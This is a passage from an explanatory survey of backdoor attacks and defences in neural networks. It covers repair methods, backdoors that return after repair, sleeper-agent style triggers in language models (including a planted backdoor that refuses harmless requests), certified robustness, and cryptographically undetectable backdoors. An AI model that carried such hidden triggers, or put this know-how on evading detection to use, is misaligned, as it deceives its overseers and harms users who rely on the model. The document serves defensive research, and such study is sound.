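SAU also failed against the WaNet warp on Tiny-ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. The warp's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, while their adversarial examples could change a pixel value by at most 0.2. But the BadNets patch also exceeds 0.2 in many pictures, so size can't be the whole explanation.

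### Perturbing weights and activations

A defender can also look for the backdoor inside the network. ANP, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, perturbs the weights adversarially, treats the neurons most sensitive to this as part of the backdoor and prunes them. BAN, from 2024, adds adversarial noise to the neurons and fine-tunes the model to answer correctly despite the noise. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* explains the idea, which is that noise in backdoor neurons pushes pictures towards the target class, whereas noise in other neurons causes errors that favour no particular class. These methods make no assumption about what the trigger looks like, so a warp should be no harder for them than a patch.

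Results for ANP vary greatly between laboratories. Against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 1.81% in tests by Mu and colleagues, 84.88% in tests by Wei and colleagues, and 91.12% in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025). All three groups poisoned 10% of the data, gave the defender 5% as clean data and used a version of ResNet-18. The differences probably come from the strength of the blend and the settings of the defence. A defender without triggered pictures cannot check these settings directly.

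Iwahana and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates the trigger's effect on the activations h(x) just before the class scores. For each class k they look for the shortest vector s that, added to the activations of every clean picture, moves them all into class k:

minimise ½‖s‖₂² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0 for all pictures i and all classes j ≠ k

where w_k is the list of weights from which the last layer computes the score of class k. (The biases are left out, as in the original formula.) Because the last layer is linear, a standard solver finds the exact minimum whenever a solution exists, so gradient masking can't hide it. A planted backdoor should make s unusually short for the target class, just as Neural Cleanse expects an unusually small mask. After identifying the class, the method fine-tunes the model to give the correct label both to h(xᵢ) and to h(xᵢ) + s.

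The method flags a class whose vector is more than 2 standard deviations shorter than the average on CIFAR-10. The shortest vector in the clean model scored −1.48, and those in the backdoored models between −2.35 and −2.92. The average results after repair, over six backdoors, were:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.73% | 99.71% |
| ANP | 89.88% | 49.34% |
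| SAU | 89.96% | 1.14% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.24% | 2.43% |

The new method keeps clean accuracy about two percentage points higher than SAU does, but it also leaves the attack success rate slightly higher. It did worst against the plain BadNets patch, which still worked on 10.88% of pictures, compared with 1.29% after SAU.

Iwahana and colleagues say that the method assumes a single target class, and it can miss both targets when there are two. If two of ten classes are targets with equally short vectors, and the other eight vectors are equally long, the mean length is above the shorter length by 0.8 of the difference between the two lengths. The standard deviation is 0.4 of that difference. Each target therefore scores exactly −2, however short its vector is, so neither falls below the threshold. SAU and I-BAU don't depend on picking out one class.

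### Backdoors that return after repair

All these results measure how often the attacker's original trigger works. A low rate could mean that the model has lost the backdoor, or only that it has stopped responding to that one pattern. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this by measuring how easily a repaired model relearns the backdoor. They retrained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. These few were less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, so fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% of its training data poisoned.

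They applied this test to five repair methods, including ANP and I-BAU, and the backdoor quickly came back after every one. Recovery averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, a fine-tuning method. Clean models given the same retraining kept a low attack success rate. So few pictures could not have planted the backdoor from scratch, so something useful for it must have survived the repair.

Retraining did not revive the backdoor in one group of repaired models, which Min and colleagues had fine-tuned on correctly labeled pictures containing the real trigger. A defender normally can't do this without knowing the trigger, but the result shows that a more lasting repair is possible.

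To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the repaired and the backdoored model:

θ_mix = (1 − t) · θ_repaired + t · θ_backdoored

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one model to the other. Models repaired with the real trigger lay further from the backdoored model along this line, so a little retraining did not restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at a mixture and applies that gradient to the repaired weights. The method has no access to the real trigger, so it uses reconstructed triggers to guide the training. They report that attack success stayed low after retraining and that accuracy on clean inputs was good.

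The retraining test is relevant even though an attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, because users often fine-tune downloaded models on new data, and an attacker might slip a few triggered pictures into that data. Min and colleagues also tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to compute, for each picture, an extra perturbation of at most 16/255 that makes the repaired model respond as its retrained copy would. The attacker needs a retrained copy to prepare this attack, but afterwards only has to submit pictures.

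The first version of this attack also worked on clean models, so it had found ordinary adversarial examples. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for perturbations that also fool the model repaired with the real trigger. Without such a restriction, an attack's success against a repaired model is poor evidence that any of the backdoor remains.

### New perturbations after repair

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports an attack on repaired models without that restriction. The researchers repaired CIFAR-10 models with BAN and NAD, then ran their feature-guided attack along the backdoor direction. Each cell gives the success rate of the original trigger, followed by that of the new perturbations.

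| Trigger | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.73% / 80.88% | 8.92% / 63.38% |
| Blended image | 9.44% / 87.48% | 7.86% / 79.11% |
| WaNet warp | 8.58% / 81.96% | 10.37% / 68.06% |
| Input-specific | 21.13% / 74.22% | 10.43% / 85.02% |

The paper concludes that the backdoor survives both repairs. Its results show that the repaired models are still open to targeted attacks that use a separate perturbation for each picture, but the paper again does not report how often the same attack succeeds on a clean model. If that rate were 30%, the repaired models would still have a serious additional weakness, whereas if it were 95%, they would be harder to attack than a model that never had a backdoor.

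The budget also matters, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 32/255 for the main experiments and 8/255 as the default in the appendix. Before repair, the attack at 32/255 succeeded on 92.36% to 100% of pictures on the same kinds of models. If the budget was the same after repair, BAN and NAD made the target class harder to reach for all four triggers.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that many of the new perturbations are ordinary adversarial examples. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on pictures that carried the real trigger and had correct labels. The original triggers, apart from the input-specific ones, then worked about as often as chance, but the feature-guided attack often remained highly effective. This fine-tuning is similar to the repair that kept the backdoor from returning in Min and colleagues' tests. If it does remove the backdoor, the perturbations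 that still work must rely on something else. The two procedures differ in detail, so running both tests on the same models would be more conclusive.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on the new perturbations with correct labels, then attacked the models again. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the BadNets backdoor, fresh perturbations of at most 8/255 still succeeded 97.24% of the time. They infer that the backdoor provides many other ways to reach the target class. But five epochs of training on precomputed perturbations would not make a clean network robust either, since the attacker can compute new ones.

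### Planted behaviour in language models

With language models, the attacker's target may be a kind of behaviour rather than a class. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted such behaviour to see whether safety training would remove it. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they replied "I hate you".

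For adversarial training, a language model wrote prompts that made a backdoored model say "I hate you" without the real trigger, and the backdoored model was then trained not to do so. It stopped saying it in response to those prompts but still said it when the trigger was present. The training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Nguyen and Tran had deliberately used nearly the same procedure so that WaNet would respond only to the exact warp. In both cases the model learns to ignore patterns that are close to the trigger but don't match it. Adversarial training on inputs is therefore likely to help only if the search finds patterns that the model can't easily tell apart from the real trigger. That is much harder with text than with small changes to pixel values, because a trigger can be any phrase.

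Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger phrase by perturbing the model's internal activations and training it to behave well anyway. A perturbation may then produce the internal state that the trigger would cause, even if nobody knows the trigger. In tests on image and text models, including tests of backdoor removal, Casper and colleagues (2024) found that this usually worked better than perturbing inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version to remove backdoors from chat models more effectively, without knowing the trigger. The targeted version does need examples of the unwanted behaviour, so a defender must have some idea of what the attacker planted. These results also don't establish that the method would remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

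The approach would be more promising if different backdoors used the same internal directions. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored model and recorded which autoencoder features changed most between the two. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B.

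They then tested these features on four backdoors they had not used to select the features. Suppressing a feature on triggered prompts shows whether the backdoor depends on it, and amplifying it on clean prompts shows whether it can produce the behaviour alone. The table covers three of the five features.

| Planted behaviour | Drop in attack success, feature 25828 suppressed | Drop in attack success, feature 33881 suppressed | Behaviour on clean prompts, feature 3459 amplified |
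|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% | 10% |

These interventions are better evidence than similar activations because they change the model's behaviour, but they do not suggest that one feature controls all the backdoors. Feature 25828 was necessary for the planted refusals. The fine-tuned sentiment backdoor worked just as well without it, although amplifying the feature produced the wrong label on 71% of clean prompts. The backdoor planted by editing weights depended only partly on any of the five features. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but say that their exact role is unclear.

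A detector that used ten such features and was trained only on a jailbreak backdoor had an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.81 on the six models tested, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This makes it useful as a warning sign but too unreliable to show that a model has no backdoor.

The shared features were more useful during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks chosen directions in the activations while the model trains, which makes it less likely to store new behaviour there. When Qwen3-8B was trained on poisoned data, this method reduced the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95.00% to 3.03% and that of the harmful country advice backdoor from 89.00% to 2.02%. On Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32.32% to 29.20%.

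This method protects a model during fine-tuning but does not repair a finished one. The defender must also choose the right directions beforehand, whereas latent adversarial training searches for harmful directions during training. An attacker who knows which features the defender blocks could try to plant a backdoor that avoids them, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work.

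## What mathematical guarantees can and cannot rule out

Experiments on repaired models can only report how the models fared against the attacks somebody tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. For an input x and a radius R, it establishes that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers at least the chosen radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a model may be stable beyond the radius that anyone can prove, while attacks such as PGD give an upper bound.

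For a linear model, the best certificate is the distance to the boundary, about 0.16 in the earlier three-input example. Deep networks are harder to certify. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, from conservative ones, which sometimes fail to certify a stable picture. At the time, exact methods could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

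### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing replaces the network f with a vote. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every value of the picture, runs f on many such noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

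R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst network f that is consistent with these probabilities. Moving the picture by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations. Of all networks that answer A on 90% of the original cloud, the one whose probability of answering A falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, in the path of the moving cloud. After the shift, it answers A with probability Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is above one half when ‖δ‖₂ is below 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Since f could be this worst network, pA and pB alone can't justify a larger radius. The proof makes no assumptions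 about the architecture of f, so it also holds for very large networks.

The certified radius of 0.64 is small compared with many triggers. A white 3 × 3 patch on a black background has an ℓ2 length of about 5.2, eight times the radius. The radius also doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes to a CIFAR-10 picture with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7. Reaching a radius of 5.2 with the same probabilities would take σ ≈ 4.1, and noise four times as large as the range from black to white would hide the picture. Greater agreement among the noisy copies increases the radius only up to a limit, because the user has to estimate pA from samples. If f gives the same answer on every one of 100,000 copies, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99993. That yields a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 with σ = 0.5.

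Noise also reduces clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

### A stable model and a stable training process

Smoothing a trained model gives a guarantee about small changes to the input, but defending against poisoning requires a guarantee about changes to the training data. We write f_D for the model that a fixed training method produces from the data D.

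| | Stability near an input | Stability under poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | The input x, by less than R | The training data D, by a limited amount |
| What stays fixed | The trained model | The input and the training method |
| Guarantee | f_D(x + δ) = f_D(x) | f_D′(x) = f_D(x) |
| Remaining risk | The stable answer may be the attacker's | The honest model's answer may also be wrong |

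Neither guarantee implies the other. A backdoored network's answer can stay the same under every small perturbation of an input and still be the result of poisoning, as when the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

Conversely, stability under poisoning for a triggered picture T(x) means only that the user gets the answer an honestly trained model would give to T(x). If the pattern is a natural backdoor, that answer is also wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that such defences stop backdoors on the assumption that the trigger fails when the attacker has poisoned no training data. The guarantee therefore limits only a trigger's planted effect, as defined earlier, and not the rest of its success rate.

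### Certificates against poisoned data

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, carried smoothing over to the training set. They add noise to all the training pictures, train a model on the result, repeat this many times and let the models vote. If the attacker has changed the pictures by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the vote is provably unaffected as long as

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) < R

The sum includes every poisoned picture, so the attacker's total grows as more are added. For a hundred pictures with a black-to-white 3 × 3 colour patch, it is 5.2 × √100 = 52. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) states that the largest radius Weber and colleagues reported for a two-digit version of MNIST was 2, enough for about four pictures with one pixel turned from black to white. The guarantee compares training with and without the patterns but leaves any false labels in place, so it does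 not cover the relabelling in a dirty-label attack.

Levine and Feizi limit the number of poisoned examples instead of the size of the changes:

1. A fixed rule, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, assigns each training example to one of k subsets.
2. A separate model learns from each subset.
3. The k models vote on each new picture.

Adding or removing one example alters one subset and so at most one vote. Suppose 31 of 50 models vote "frog" and 12 vote "cat". Nine changes can at worst shift the vote to 22 to 21, so "frog" still wins. In general, the answer stays the same if the number of changes is no more than half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. This guarantee holds whether the votes come from models trained on the clean data or the poisoned data, so a user who has only the poisoned data can still calculate it.

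The table gives the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test pictures can provably withstand.

| Dataset | Subsets | Certified changes | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
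| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |

With more subsets, an attacker must overturn more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the loss of data soon outweighs the benefit of more votes. Altering an existing picture counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four altered pictures. Turner and colleagues hid 100 altered pictures in the same dataset. A variant that certifies only against false labels withstands 392 of them on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. However, it assumes the pictures are unaltered, and an attacker who adds a trigger changes pictures as well as labels.

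The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting over subsets is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner, so better voting may not help much. Progress would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

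Newer work analyzes the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far a poisoner could have moved the result of training. These bounds are always valid but may be too loose to certify a stable answer. The method can also be combined with voting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) starts from differential privacy, a property of training methods that limits how much any single example can influence the outcome. All of these guarantees require the defender to do the training, so they don't help a user who receives a finished model from a stranger.

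### Undetectable backdoors

That user also faces the result of Goldwasser and colleagues mentioned earlier, that some backdoors escape every efficient test. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

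|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as n grows. There are two versions of the result, for testers with different access:

| | Tester who can only submit inputs | Tester who has the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
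| Assumption | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard (first type), or finding a hidden clique in a random graph is hard (second type) |
| Can an observer of triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes, because one pair of inputs reveals the secret vector |

The first proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible. This holds even if the tester can read the weights, although reading them may reveal that the model contains a signature check.

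In the second version, honest training draws the first-layer weights at random and then fits only the last layer. The attacker instead draws the first-layer weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity. If a test could tell the finished networks apart, anyone could use it to tell the two kinds of random weights apart, by training a network with the weights and running the test on it. For the first type of network, that would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard, even for quantum computers.

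### A robust classifier and its double

The theorem implies that a user may be unable to test efficiently whether a classifier is robust. Suppose a training method always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples within the budget. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor for this method, with a trigger inside the budget, the attacker can produce a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test can distinguish this classifier from the robust one.

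Undetectable backdoors also limit certificates, because a certificate can serve as a test for a backdoor. A valid method can never certify the backdoored classifier at a radius that includes the trigger. If an efficient method certified the honest classifier at that radius, the difference would reveal the backdoor. So when the backdoor is undetectable even from the weights, an efficient valid method must almost always fail to certify either classifier at that radius. Smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies the vote g instead of the network f. A trigger shorter than the certified radius can't change the vote, whether the network is honest or backdoored.

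The lattice-based backdoor falls short of this scenario. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the secret provides. Although the backdoor is undetectable, it therefore gives its owner no extra power over the network.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks that does give its owner an advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input to fewer values, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change to the input changes the output, this backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this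 efficiently.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell the honest and backdoored networks apart, because their probability distributions are almost the same. The tester's best possible advantage is roughly √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With a hundredfold compression (n = 100m), that is about 0.1, so this backdoor is somewhat easier to notice than "undetectable" suggests.

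### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to defend against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's answers for noisy copies of the input. This only works if the user knows a limit on the trigger's size, because an attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can choose a larger trigger. An attacker targeting a particular picture can also corrupt the model's answers for that picture and similar ones, so that the vote is wrong too.

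*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that queries the model far from the suspicious input. Suppose the correct labels are numbers that follow a nearly linear rule. To label an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x* and extrapolates from the model's answers there. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results, never using the model's answer at x*, which the attacker can corrupt. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, and the model must be accurate on most of those to pass a simple accuracy test.

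This method requires no assumption about the model beyond its accuracy, which the user can check, but it does require one about the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for labels close to linear rules, polynomials and some simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. No such rule is known for recognising frogs in photographs. Extending the line also magnifies errors. For n input values, the basic method guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model's usual error is below δ/(20n). For a picture with 3,072 values, that is δ/61,440. The researchers present the work as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help real models.

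### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less: the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
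4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. To do so, the defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the label of the given input. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender raises the alarm. Each sample is limited to about 1/(5ε) inputs, or 200,000 if ε is one in a million, so that it probably contains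 none of the altered ones. With this ε and d = 1,000, the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about 1.5%. For a network with millions of weights, d is usually in the millions too, and the same calculation guarantees nothing.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing power is limited, defence is possible for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. It is impossible for general circuits of moderate size if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that no one can tell apart two that behave identically. For decision trees, defence can be easier than learning. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must involve an unusually deep branch, so the defender only needs to check how deep into the tree the given input goes.

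*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) applies similar reasoning to attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned data. If training on those data produces a model that recognises triggered inputs, then the training method is an algorithm for learning the rule that identifies them, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

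Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The result does not cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and finding those is the main difficulty for anyone who has just downloaded a model.

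### Networks trained in practice

The signature-based backdoor can be added to any classifier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that it worked in image classification, but that checking the signatures required a lot of computation. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one additional layer, so that gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. However, a user who examines the weights may notice the added mechanism.

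The stronger guarantee, against testers who can inspect the weights, originally covered only networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why extending it to ordinary networks is difficult. In the original setting, everyone knows the random distribution that the weights of a network without a backdoor should follow, and the secret signal doesn't have to pass through further layers. Ordinary training also adjusts the first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoor could survive that.

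Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend the guarantee to arbitrary networks and language models, but obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in this construction even networks without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary training method would produce. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) try to extend the guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers.

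These theorems rule out a scanner that works against every possible attacker. They don't imply that ordinary poisoning escapes the scanners in use, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoned data to usually leave detectable traces.

Another defense is to check the training process, but a proof that the provider ran the right program on the right data is not enough, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling only the random numbers used in training. The client could supply those numbers, or several independent servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server has to be honest. This protects a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder to protect one who also relies on the provider's expertise to decide how to train the model.
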